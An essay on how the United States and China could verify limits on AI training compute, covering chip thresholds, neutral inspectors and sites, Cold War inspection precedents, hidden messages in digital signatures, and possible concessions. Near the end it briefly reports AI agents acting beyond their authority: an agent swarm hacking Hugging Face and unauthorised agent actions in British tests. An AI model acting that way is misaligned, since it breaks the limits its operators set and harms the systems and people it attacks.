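3. Any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents has to be in a monitored facility.

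The United States and China would each verify the other's compliance independently. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, while the coalition developed tamper-resistant features to build into them. Neither government would have to trust a feature from the other country's chipmakers, such as Nvidia or Huawei, on the first day.

A limit of sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would allow about 21 of Huawei's 910C chips or 107 H20s by ChinaTalk's conversion figures. The conversion counts arithmetic and ignores memory speed, so it understates the H20, which is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. This matters for training too, because reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating answers. American negotiators could reasonably argue that the count understates China's computing power.

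Scher and colleagues argue that finding old chips is worthwhile even if new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. The arithmetic supports this, since 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents gathered in one place could do 10²⁴ operations in about an hour. Many of them reached China in small lots, which would make them very difficult to assemble but also makes them hard for inspectors to find. Their owners would have to admit to having them, which could expose suppliers to prosecution in America.

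The limit of 16 chips is much more intrusive than the thousands that Baker and colleagues have in mind, and would reach into universities and small companies. It is set low to make training slow, since 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues cite research showing that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After three years, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about 67 days. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban some AI research. Governments would have to check for banned research through interviews, informants and intelligence, because counting chips would not reveal it.

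They concede that their plan would give up the American lead, might expose secrets during inspections and includes powers that governments could abuse. They think an unrestrained race is worse in every way that matters, including the concentration of power. A reader who doubts that superintelligence is near, or that it would be so dangerous, has little reason to accept those drawbacks. They acknowledge that neither government had the political will for such a treaty in 2025, and the talks of 2026 didn't come close to producing one. They suggest starting with transparency measures and building up in stages.

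## Inspectors and test sites in third countries

Under the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the United States and China would check each other directly. A third country or an international body could take over some of that work by supplying the inspectors, running a laboratory that tests verification hardware, or hosting the computers that perform the most sensitive checks.

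| Job | Distrust it reduces | Distrust it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying inspectors | The inspected state's fear that visitors work for its rival | Whether the chips measure honestly |
| Testing hardware | Each side's fear that the other altered a device while testing it alone | Hidden functions that no laboratory can find |
| Hosting the checking computers | The fear that the inspected state will tamper with the check, or that its rival will copy the data | The chips inside those computers, and the host |

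A neutral inspector still has to work with chips whose design and manufacture someone else controls. A Swiss engineer checking an Nvidia chip's attestation would use the same Nvidia-supplied certificates and reference values as an American or Chinese engineer. Third countries therefore help mainly with distrust of inspectors and test sites.

Harack and colleagues expect governments to disagree about intermediaries. An inspecting state gets more reliable information by sending its own inspectors, while an inspected state may prefer an intermediary that can keep its secrets from the other side. Since Washington and Beijing would each inspect and be inspected, each would probably like to send its own inspectors abroad and receive neutral ones at home.

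### Who did the inspecting in the Cold War

According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, American negotiators thought a promise to disarm was empty without inspections, while Soviet negotiators thought inspections without disarmament amounted to espionage.

Neutral inspectors didn't resolve this. In 1961 Moscow rejected a single neutral administrator for a nuclear test ban and demanded a council of three, one from each bloc and one neutral, who would all have to agree before acting. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. The next year, eight non-aligned countries proposed an international commission of scientists to study suspicious tremors. Both sides said they could work from the proposal, but they read it differently. Washington wanted inspections to be compulsory, and Moscow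 wanted to choose whether to invite inspectors.

By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments of the time could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but no seismologist had calculated either number. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

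Better instruments didn't settle the matter either. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, argued that networks of seismic stations could monitor a total ban, even against a country that took extreme measures to hide small explosions. Governments still took another 14 years to agree on one. Opponents could always point to cavity decoupling, which means muffling a test by setting it off in a large underground chamber. Daley notes that the technique was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each camp chose the ones that suited it. Negotiators of a limit on AI training would have the same argument over how small a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect.

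The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, was the breakthrough for on-site inspection. As the Senate took up the treaty, Halsted wrote in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* that the leading role of inspections was a major reason for its broad public support. The inspectors came from the two countries. For 13 years, up to 30 Americans at a time were stationed outside a missile factory in Votkinsk, about 600 miles east of Moscow, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

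The Votkinsk factory had built the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and went on building the SS-25, which it allowed. The two looked alike in their closed canisters. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* describes the system the Americans used at the factory's gate and perimeter to count the missiles leaving. The Americans added an X-ray machine to see what was in the canisters. Moscow worried about what else the images would show, and in March 1990, during an argument over how to operate the machine, Soviet officials sent missiles out of the gate unscanned. The two governments settled the dispute within months, and the inspections continued.

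The INF Treaty involved third countries because many of the missiles were on their soil. Five West European governments agreed to admit Soviet inspectors to American bases. An AI agreement would need similar consent from the Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies rent computing power.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is the best precedent for testing equipment before a treaty depends on it. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but Washington suspected Moscow of exceeding the limit and didn't trust estimates from distant seismic stations. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The Americans put a cable in a hole near the bomb and calculated the size of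 the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable.

Each team brought its own instruments and the host measured the same explosion with its own, so the two sides could compare results. In 1990 they agreed on new verification rules, and the 1974 treaty came into force. To address suspicion of the equipment, the rules required a visiting team to bring two identical sets, so that the host could examine one while the team used the other. This works well for cables and recorders but would work less well for AI chips, because nobody can prove that two chips are identical.

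### China's own experience

China took no part in those arrangements, but it has admitted international inspectors for more than three decades.

China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1984, and its agreement to accept inspections took effect in 1989. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it didn't have to accept any. China draws up a list of civilian sites, and the agency picks a few of them to inspect. These have included a uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi province that Russia supplied, so Chinese officials have experience of letting foreigners inspect sensitive foreign technology in China. The United States has a similar voluntary arrangement. Neither arrangement covers military sites, which is a serious gap if an AI agreement is meant to include military data centres.

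The Chemical Weapons Convention is more demanding. China has been a member since it took effect in 1997 and has received hundreds of inspections, including many at sites where Japan abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical factories with valuable trade secrets, and these visits are the closest match to inspecting a commercial data centre. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none ever has. In 2018, China voted against letting the convention's inspectors name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, but the measure passed. China has been comfortable with routine visits under fixed rules but much less comfortable with letting a majority vote expand inspectors' powers.

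China's record on nuclear testing is mixed. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, has not ratified it. During the negotiations China objected to letting countries demand inspections based on their own intelligence, and it secured a rule that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve each inspection. China hosts 11 of the treaty's monitoring stations and a laboratory. Chinese staff run them, and the data go to Vienna. The treaty's organisation certified the first of these stations only in December 2016, twenty years after China signed.

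China has also been through an inspection in a third country that began with an American accusation. In 1993 Washington said that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Beijing denied it, and the two governments agreed that Saudi and Chinese officials would search the ship in the Saudi port of Dammam, with American experts as technical advisers to the Saudis. They found none of the chemicals. The United States refused to apologise, and Chinese officials and commentators still cite the case as an example of American bullying. The neutral port made the search possible, and all three countries signed the findings. But Beijing would probably want an AI agreement to say what an accuser owes after a false alarm, especially since unintentional computing errors will cause some.

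### A foreign sensor on the host's soil

In the early 1970s, Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, faced the problem of a distrusted verification device while designing seismic stations to put in the Soviet Union under a possible test ban. In *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, Gustavus Simmons describes two requirements that seemed to conflict. The Soviets had to be able to read every message, in case the station sent home more than the treaty allowed, and the Americans had to know that the Soviets hadn't forged a message to hide a test. Ordinary encryption would satisfy the Americans, but it would hide the content from the Soviets.

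In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. The station would send its readings unencrypted, followed by a short code computed from all of them with a secret key. The Americans would later release the key so the Soviets could recompute the code and confirm that it hid nothing. By then the station would be using a new key, so the old one could not be used to forge readings. The Soviets would have to trust the Americans only between the sending of a message and the release of its key.

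Public-key cryptography, which appeared a few years later, removed even that delay. The station could sign its readings with a secret key and would erase the key if anyone tampered with the station. The Soviets could use a public key to read each message before letting it out of the country.

The remaining problem was that the Americans knew the secret key. If they announced that a station had recorded an illegal test, the Soviets could accuse them of inventing the message, and no outsider could tell who was lying. Simmons proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and at least one outside arbiter each build a signing device and connect the devices in a chain, so that a forger would need all of their secret keys. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a later Sandia paper, concludes that each participant need trust only the part it contributed.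 A third country could therefore play a useful role without providing inspectors or a building.

#### Messages hidden in a signature

Simmons also discovered that a valid signature can carry a secret message. The discovery grew out of a 1978 American plan to let the Soviets learn how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them (Simmons 1998, *The history of subliminal channels*). The Soviets would accept only signed messages that the Americans couldn't forge. But a signature that hid even ten bits could reveal which silo it came from, because ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

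Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, shows how this works in a signature scheme by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal. The signer has a permanent secret key, *u*, and picks a new random number, *r*, for each message. The signature on a message *m* consists of two numbers. The first, *x*, is calculated from *r*, and the second, *y*, is chosen to satisfy

*m* = *ux* + *ry*

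in arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed large number. The host sees *m*, *x* and *y* but doesn't know *u* or *r*, so it has one equation with two unknowns. A distant accomplice who knows *u* has only one unknown left and can solve for *r*. If the signer uses a secret message as *r* instead of a random number, the accomplice can read it. The signature is still valid, and the host can't tell that anything is wrong.

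The elliptic-curve signatures common in modern hardware have the same weakness. A signature that uses 256-bit numbers can hide about 256 bits, enough for an encryption key. Suppose an Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre signs a report for Washington, and Washington secretly holds a copy of the chip's signing key. Chinese officials could read the whole report and still miss a stolen encryption key hidden in the signature. Report-only firmware and one-way links would not prevent this, because the hidden message travels with the report that China agreed to send.

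*Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt 1988) proposes that the host help make the signature. The host and signer would jointly generate the signature's random number, as governments could for attestation requests, and the host would check that the signer had used it before passing the signature on. The signer could then no longer choose a number that carries a hidden message, and the host still couldn't forge a signature. Another option is a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message, so the signer can't hide information in the choice of signature. A treaty's technical rules could include either method, but chips would need to support it. Desmedt notes that a device could also signal through the timing of its messages, which the host would have to control separately.

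#### Why a verification chip is harder

A foreign verification chip poses the same problem as the seismic station. The host wants to know that the chip sends only what the treaty allows, and the inspecting state wants to know that its reports are genuine. Sandia and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment were still working on this problem long after the Cold War. *FPGA Authentication Methods*, their joint report on reprogrammable chips, describes persuading the other party to trust treaty equipment as one of the greatest challenges in designing it, whichever side supplies it.

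Simmons's solution is less useful for AI chips than it first appears because it protects data only after the sensor has produced them. The later Sandia paper explicitly assumes a working measuring system. A chain of American, Chinese and Swiss signatures would prove that nobody had altered a chip's count of its operations, but not that the original count was correct.

The other difference is who builds the sensor. The Americans planned to put their own instruments in Soviet ground. If Beijing relied on an Nvidia chip in Texas, it would be monitoring the United States with an American-designed sensor, as if the Americans had relied on a seismic station built by the Soviets. Simmons's approach therefore suits a Chinese-built monitoring device on a Texas data centre much better than it suits the chips inside. Sandia has since worked on the Red Box, which would suit such a device. According to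 *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data*, it signs readings from monitoring equipment so that the host can review them and black out sensitive parts, while the other side can still tell that the rest is authentic.

### The Oxford proposal for shared sites

Harack and colleagues, whose Oxford report doubts that anyone can fully inspect an advanced chip, propose two kinds of shared site.

The simpler option is a laboratory where both governments test a device together. If China tests a network tap and then hands it to the United States, China can't be sure that the Americans didn't alter it during their tests. The United States would have the same doubt about China if it tested first. In a joint laboratory, each side can use its own instruments while watching the other, and the device then goes straight into use under seal. This could work well for simple monitoring devices.

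The more ambitious site is a data centre that both governments verify, preferably in a country not closely aligned with either. It does much the same job as Cankaya's sealed audit room, but outside the inspected state. A check of a Chinese training run would go like this:

1. Before the centre opens, American and Chinese engineers inspect all its hardware. Afterwards both monitor the building, and nothing goes in or out unless both agree.
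2. During the run, the data centre in China issues hash commitments to its work.
3. China later sends the underlying data to the neutral centre in encrypted form, and the United States sends its tests.
4. The neutral centre's computers confirm that the data match the hashes and run the tests. Both governments have approved the code in advance.
5. Both governments receive the result, and the computers erase everything else.

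The American tests may need as much protection as the Chinese data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a test for knowledge of biological weapons, which might itself contain such knowledge. A developer who had seen the questions could also train a model to pass them without making it any safer. A neutral site is better for these tests than a room inside a Chinese data centre, because the Americans would not have to bring them into China.

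The 100 steps of the 405-billion-parameter training run described earlier take up 81 terabytes, which fits on a few large disks. A courier could deliver the disks, so the centre wouldn't need an internet connection.

Some questions may need human judgement. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors could examine material the computers pick out and give both governments a yes-or-no answer, perhaps with a signal as simple as a flag visible from outside the building. But the assessors would remember what they had seen, so they might have to accept a ban on working for any government or leading AI company for some years. In an extreme case they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

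The proposal's biggest weakness is its computers, because it relies on confidential computing to keep each side's data from the other, and the best chips for that are American. OpenMined, a non-profit, has already used similar methods with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to run approved code on data that the participants kept private from each other. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but that it might be foolhardy to rely on it against the United States or China. Joint guards would make physical attacks much harder, but they couldn't stop a hidden function already in the chip when it arrived.

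A neutral centre could reduce this problem by having each government bring its own computers, as in Cankaya's sealed room. It could also use older, simpler chips for some checks, because it only has to test small samples. Harack and colleagues say construction could plausibly start immediately, but nobody has publicly shown how to make such a building secure enough, and they consider its feasibility one of the main open questions in AI verification.

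Nothing can stop the host from seizing the building, so each government might keep the right to erase or destroy its memory devices without asking the other. Harack and colleagues also see a possible benefit in this risk, because if both countries gradually moved some of their ordinary AI computing to neutral territory, each would lose some of its computing by quitting the agreement. They would have to move equal shares of their totals rather than equal numbers of chips, because the American total is much larger.

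### Which hosts each government might accept

Neither government has publicly named a country it would accept as host, so the objections here are inferences from their past behaviour.

| Possible host | In its favour | Beijing's likely objection | Washington's likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Long history of neutrality and of hosting arms talks | Crypto AG, and Swiss sanctions on Russia | Few |
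| Austria | Home of the IAEA and the test-ban organisation | Member of the European Union | Vienna's reputation as a centre for spies |
| Singapore | Good relations with both, and real AI expertise | Regular visits by American warships | Suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips |
| United Arab Emirates | Money, electricity and very large data centres | Dependence on American chips | Its companies' past ties to China |
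| Kazakhstan | Hosts a uranium reserve for the IAEA | Little AI expertise | Alliance with Russia and a border with China |

Crypto AG shows why neutrality alone won't reassure Beijing. The Swiss company sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, many of which trusted it partly because it was Swiss. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines to read customers' messages. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993. China was never a customer, reportedly because it was suspicious of the company's Western ties.

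International bodies have a similar problem. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. Many of those inspectors were on loan from national governments, but when the UN set up a new inspection body in 1999, it made the staff UN employees. An AI inspectorate should also employ its inspectors directly. It would also need technical limits on what inspectors could take away. Daley calls this filterability, which means that an inspected state should be able to check for itself what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He warns that without it, governments restrict access because they fear spying, critics demand more intrusive checks because doubts remain, and those checks increase the fear of spying.

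Washington and Beijing also disagree about which institution should be in charge. China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, and in 2025 it proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Washington would not accept inspectors from an organisation based in China, and its hostility to global AI governance makes a new UN inspectorate unlikely too. A small body that answers only to the two governments would avoid both objections.

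Expertise is scarce outside the United States, China and their allies. TechInsights, the company best known for taking apart Huawei's chips, is Canadian, and in October 2025 Beijing blacklisted it, barring Chinese companies from dealing with it. The UK AI Security Institute has some of the most experienced testers of advanced models, but Britain is one of America's closest allies. A neutral laboratory would probably have to hire Americans and Chinese or spend years training its own staff.

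A neutral data centre would also need chips, and Washington could refuse the export licence or delay spare parts. Nvidia's new requirement that foreign neoclouds use its monitoring software shows that conditions can change after a sale. Beijing would want the equipment and several years' worth of spares on site before relying on the data centre.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that verification built into hardware is particularly attractive where no third party has everyone's trust, but says the hardware would need multilateral auditing to rule out backdoors. Somebody has to do that auditing, so hardware reduces the need for a trusted third party without eliminating it.

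Both governments might most easily accept an arrangement in which the host provides little more than land, electricity and guards for the outer fence, while American and Chinese staff do the technical work side by side. Cold War inspections mostly worked this way, and the host's lack of expertise would matter less.

Using more than one host would also help. Sandia's security review of the test-ban system, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, identified the international data centre as a potential single point of failure, and an AI agreement with one neutral site would have the same problem. Harack and colleagues add that having several sites would stop any one host from extracting concessions by threatening to close its own. Two centres, say in Singapore and Kazakhstan, could repeat each other's checks, so a host would have to corrupt both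 to falsify a result. But China's models and America's secret tests could then leak from two places.

A joint laboratory could open much sooner than a neutral data centre, because it would handle monitoring devices and sample chips, not anyone's models. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body of seismologists, began work long before governments agreed on the test-ban treaty, and spent two decades developing and testing methods that were later used in the treaty's monitoring system. Daley cites the group as evidence that technical work can start before an agreement, but thinks AI is moving too fast to work at that pace again. He suggests short rounds of testing instead, which could start as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

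## Concessions that could make vendor-built features acceptable

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence so far of what Chinese participants might accept. Twelve Chinese and Western researchers published the paper on 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It comes from the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings Chinese and Western scientists together to discuss AI risks.

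Shih and colleagues think verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. They draw lessons from past cooperation and consider how to turn a broad goal into a concrete, checkable claim, as the example rule does with its count of operations. They discuss three ways to check such claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Going by the names, vendor-built features would count as infrastructure-based. They describe the three approaches as complementary, which fits an agreement that combines chip features with other evidence better than one that relies on chip features alone.

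The twelve researchers also consider how to make research on verification "mutually trusted", and they don't present any mechanism as ready to use. They write that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, and will have to involve public authorities and industry. That involvement matters because the researchers can't commit a government, Nvidia or Huawei to anything.

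*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a joint research project would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that verification mechanisms may be a suitable area for cooperation. By those tests, two governments could examine a network tap together fairly safely. Designing a secure AI chip together would be much riskier, because Chinese engineers would learn a lot about making AI chips.

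### Who speaks for Beijing

The Chinese government's statements are far more general. On 19 May the foreign ministry said the two countries should work together on AI development and governance. In July, Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to safety, as CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, noted. A government white paper on arms control from November 2025 called for human control over weapon systems, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. These statements set out principles but not how one country would check another. The official bodies that have discussed American chips in detail, the CAC and the Ministry of State Security, have only warned about them.

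Beijing doesn't oppose verification in general. It has long supported adding a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, a proposal the United States rejected in 2001.

Chinese scholars, who work at state universities and often advise officials, have been more specific, though their articles are not government policy. Dong (2026), who teaches at Tsinghua, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that it is a mistake to delay cooperation until trust is rebuilt, since Cold War arms control began without it. Dong suggests tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs are meant to provide something close to this.

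Dong objects to who runs the checks, arguing that American institutions write the standards for American products and that access to the results depends more on political alliances than on safety records. Dong therefore calls for verification that is "continuous, independent and jointly designed". Dong doesn't discuss chip vendors, but the same objection would apply to an attestation service that Nvidia runs by itself.

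Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok (2026) that the incident channel didn't require strategic trust because it rested on shared vulnerabilities (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). A more cautious essay from Tsinghua CISS, on AI and nuclear weapons, says that mutual transparency about strategic capabilities will be difficult in the near term.

*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants at Fudan University's AI governance centre, says that China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on supply chains it sees as "unstable, uncontrollable or insecure". The researchers also object to an American rule from January 2026 that requires chips bound for China to pass through the United States first for testing. They write that this detour has increased Chinese fears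 of tampering and backdoors.

These scholars seem open to verification as long as China helps design it and doesn't have to depend on American suppliers. Vendor-built features currently meet neither condition, so concessions would have to change who controls them.

### What each side could offer

| Concession | Main cost | Can it be reversed? | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By Washington** | | | |
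| Legal ban on shutdown functions in treaty hardware | Loses a way to punish violations | Yes, by a later Congress | Read the law, though this doesn't show what is in the chips |
| Keeping treaty data out of export enforcement | Must ignore smuggled chips it learns about | Yes, and it would still have the data | Watch for prosecutions that only treaty data could explain |
| Disclosing designs and firmware | Helps Chinese chipmakers | No | Compile the firmware and compare it with what the chips run |
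| Joint control of firmware | Beijing could block a security fix | Hard on delivered chips, easy on new ones | Try to install firmware with one signature missing |
| Selling more chips | Adds to China's computing power | Only for future deliveries | Count what arrives |
| Equal inspection of American data centres | Exposes company and military secrets | Yes, but openly | Send inspectors |
| **By Beijing** | | | |
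| Access to sites | Shows the size and pace of its AI programme | Yes, but openly | Send inspectors |
| Declaring Chinese-made chips | Shows where export controls hurt most | No | Compare with wafer supplies and visit sites |
| Accepting foreign monitoring devices | Risks leaks of models and customer data | Yes, but openly | See whether the devices keep reporting |

The ban on shutdown functions would be the easiest concession for Washington, since Nvidia already opposes them. For the ban to be worth much, the law should also bar courts and agencies from ordering a vendor to sign firmware that stops chips or falsifies reports, because American surveillance law leaves unclear whether they can. It should also protect employees who report such an order. Congress would have to reconcile the ban with the Chip Security Act, whose wording doesn't rule out a mechanism that disables chips. Beijing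 would have warning if a later Congress moved to repeal the ban, but a secret violation would be harder to detect.

Separating the treaty from export enforcement is harder because the same tools serve both. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and what for, all of which could be in place in about a year. It adds that these methods could help monitor future international agreements. This overlap saves American officials work, but it gives Chinese officials reason to expect that treaty data will end up at the Commerce Department.

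A promise not to misuse the data would be difficult to check, so collecting less data would be better. Direct anonymous attestation, which the security chips in ordinary computers have supported since the 2000s, lets a chip prove that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. One version lets the checker detect when the same chip sends two reports on the same day, so an operator couldn't use one stolen key to impersonate a thousand chips. Washington would get the operation totals it needs, but no serial numbers that it could trace back to a smuggler. Nvidia's current system certifies each chip individually, so this would require at least new firmware.

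Design disclosure can't be undone, which is a good reason to limit it to the firmware and the circuits that sign reports. According to Fudan University, US secretary of state Marco Rubio has called it "dumb" to sell the most advanced chips to a country that could reverse-engineer them. Handing over complete designs would be worse. Even a limited disclosure might need an export licence, because US rules treat showing controlled technology to foreign experts as an export.

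Nvidia could more easily accept joint control of firmware if it applied only to a separate firmware version for treaty chips. A dispute between Washington and Beijing could then delay fixes for those chips without affecting Nvidia's other customers. Beijing could test the arrangement on chips it owns by trying to load firmware signed only by Nvidia. If the chip rejected it, Nvidia could not change the firmware alone through the normal update process, though a hidden way to do so might still exist.

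Changing the terms of chip sales might do more to persuade Beijing than permitting the sales. The 600,000 H200s that sat in Hong Kong in early November suggest that American permission isn't the main constraint on Chinese purchases. The two governments could jointly test a sample of each shipment in a third country, so the chips would no longer have to pass through the United States, and Washington would give up little. The Fudan researchers also object to the US government's share of the revenue.

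Beijing's most difficult concession would be to declare its own chips. A full list would show American officials how well Chinese factories were coping with sanctions. Beijing could limit what they learned by handing over a hash of each entry instead, with a random number mixed in so that nobody could guess the content. Inspectors would choose entries at random, and Beijing would reveal those entries and present the chips for inspection. If one entry in 50 were false, checking 150 would expose at least one about 95% of the time. Any undeclared chip that inspectors found would itself be a violation. The number of hashes would still reveal how many chips China had declared.

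The order of concessions matters as much as which ones are made. If Washington published a chip design in exchange for site visits, Beijing could keep the design and end the visits a month later. Exchanging visits for visits and devices for devices would be safer at first, since either side can withdraw those. Both sides could then gradually disclose information that can't be taken back, such as firmware code and chip registers.

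### Three packages compared

An agreement could use vendor features as its main evidence, use them to supplement outside monitoring, or do without them. The table shows which of the five fears would remain under each option. It assumes that Washington has made the concessions on firmware and shutdown functions wherever vendor features are used, and that outside monitoring works as intended.

| Fear | Vendor features as main evidence | Vendor features as a supplement | No vendor features |
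|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of location | A hidden tracker could remain | Mostly removed, because China can see all outgoing traffic | Mostly removed |
| Theft of data | Remains, since one altered chip may be enough | Small leaks through signatures or the sealed room | Small leaks through the sealed room |
| Remote disablement | A hidden trigger could remain | A hidden trigger could remain | A hidden trigger could remain in any American chip |
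| False certificates | Remains, and could mislead the whole agreement | Remains, but only misdirects the extra audits | Removed |
| Harmful future update | Mostly removed by joint signatures | Mostly removed by joint signatures | Depends on the operator refusing updates |

A package that uses vendor features as its main evidence could be set up quickly, because recent Nvidia chips can already sign reports. It is also the hardest package to defend in Beijing, because China would have to judge US restraint by certificates from US vendors, and the same features would cover only a minority of the computing power inside China.

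If vendor-built features only supplemented other verification methods, they would just help inspectors choose extra audits. The features are much better suited to this smaller job. Even if every report from a Texas data centre were false, Beijing would waste some effort but would not be deceived.

Removing vendor features altogether would only partly reassure Beijing. A chip with a hidden shutdown circuit is dangerous whether or not it signs reports, and an Nvidia chip runs Nvidia's firmware either way. Only replacing the chip removes that danger. Removing the features would, however, prevent leaks through messages hidden in signatures, and Chinese officials would not have to explain why Nvidia's reports had become acceptable. The drawback is delay, because several parts of the outside monitoring system don't work yet. Until they do, this package would consist of inspectors, power meters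 and chip counts.

The main American objection would probably be data theft, because either package that uses outside monitoring would put Chinese devices at the edge of American companies' networks. A system like the one Cankaya designed would help answer this objection, because confidential data never leave the building.

### The case that Beijing will never agree

Delay favours Beijing, because a new AI chip takes two or three years to design and China is replacing American chips in the meantime. Chinese companies made more than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in the domestic market in 2025, according to Fudan University. Beijing could keep negotiating, without ever refusing, until so few American chips remained in Chinese data centres that their features no longer mattered.

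The features' history is also a problem for Beijing. American politicians proposed them to keep chips out of China, and Congress was close to making such checks law in December 2026. A Chinese official who accepted the same functions under another name would take a personal risk and gain little if the agreement failed.

The agreement might well fail because US policy could change. Washington blocked sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them in July, approved sales of the H200 that December and tightened its controls again in November 2026. In 2018 it left the nuclear deal with Iran while international inspectors still reported that Iran was complying. An AI chip stays in use for about five years, longer than a presidential term, so any chip sold under an agreement would probably outlast the administration that made the promises.

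This argument is nearly decisive against using vendor features as the main evidence about Chinese data centres, but it is weaker against their other uses. American data centres will keep using American chips whatever China buys, and Beijing will still want to know what those chips are doing. The record of reversals is a reason to prefer concessions that don't depend on later goodwill and that a new president couldn't undo by signing an order, such as a full set of reference values stored in Beijing, a warehouse of spare parts, or a firmware key that the chips have permanently stopped accepting.

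Lim and Kok report that Beijing has also objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. This objection is weaker against the example rule, whose limit of 10²⁶ operations is about four times the estimate for Kimi K3, one of China's largest training runs. American developers would probably reach that limit first. A limit on the number of chips, however, could preserve America's lead.

### The case that it could

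China has accepted American technology it distrusted when Chinese organisations controlled the updates and encryption or monitored the processor with their own chips. Joint control of the firmware and Chinese monitoring at the boundary would give China similar powers over Nvidia's hardware. The earlier arrangements didn't last in government offices, but an AI agreement might need to work for only a few years before the two sides replaced it with something better.

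The best reason for Beijing to agree is that it could gain a way to check American compliance. American companies own many times more computing power than China has, and China has no independent way to tell whether a promised American slowdown is real. Accepting a limited set of reports from its own data centres could be a good bargain for China if it gained access to data centres in Texas, but it would be a poor one if Beijing received only reports from Nvidia.

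Shared fear could also change the politics quickly. Lim and Kok recount how a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and Dong begins the argument for verification by citing 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in British tests. The two governments announced their incident channel in September. They had started discussing a dialogue in May, so the incidents can't be the only cause, and a channel is a small step compared with mutual inspection.

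A disaster that killed people would put more pressure on Beijing, though it might not lead it to accept American hardware. If an American model caused the disaster, Beijing could decide that American technology was the problem. Frightened governments also tend to choose measures they can check easily. The partial test ban, signed ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, covered only tests that could be detected without inspectors.

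In an emergency, though, features already in installed chips would have a great advantage because engineers can switch on reporting much faster than they can rewire a data centre. The two governments might accept weak evidence for a few months while they built a stronger system. That would work only if they had already tested the features together and agreed on an end date.

### American obstacles

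Washington may be no more ready than Beijing for vendor-built features. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may hinder verification before technical limits do.

Congress is the largest of these obstacles. A formal treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999. The president could sign a less formal agreement without the Senate, but a successor could drop it just as easily. Since 2011, spending laws have barred the White House science office and NASA from working directly with China unless Congress authorises it or the agencies meet strict conditions, including consultation with the FBI.

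Concessions on chips would themselves be unpopular. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, urged Trump not to trade American leverage on technology for "tactical stability". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

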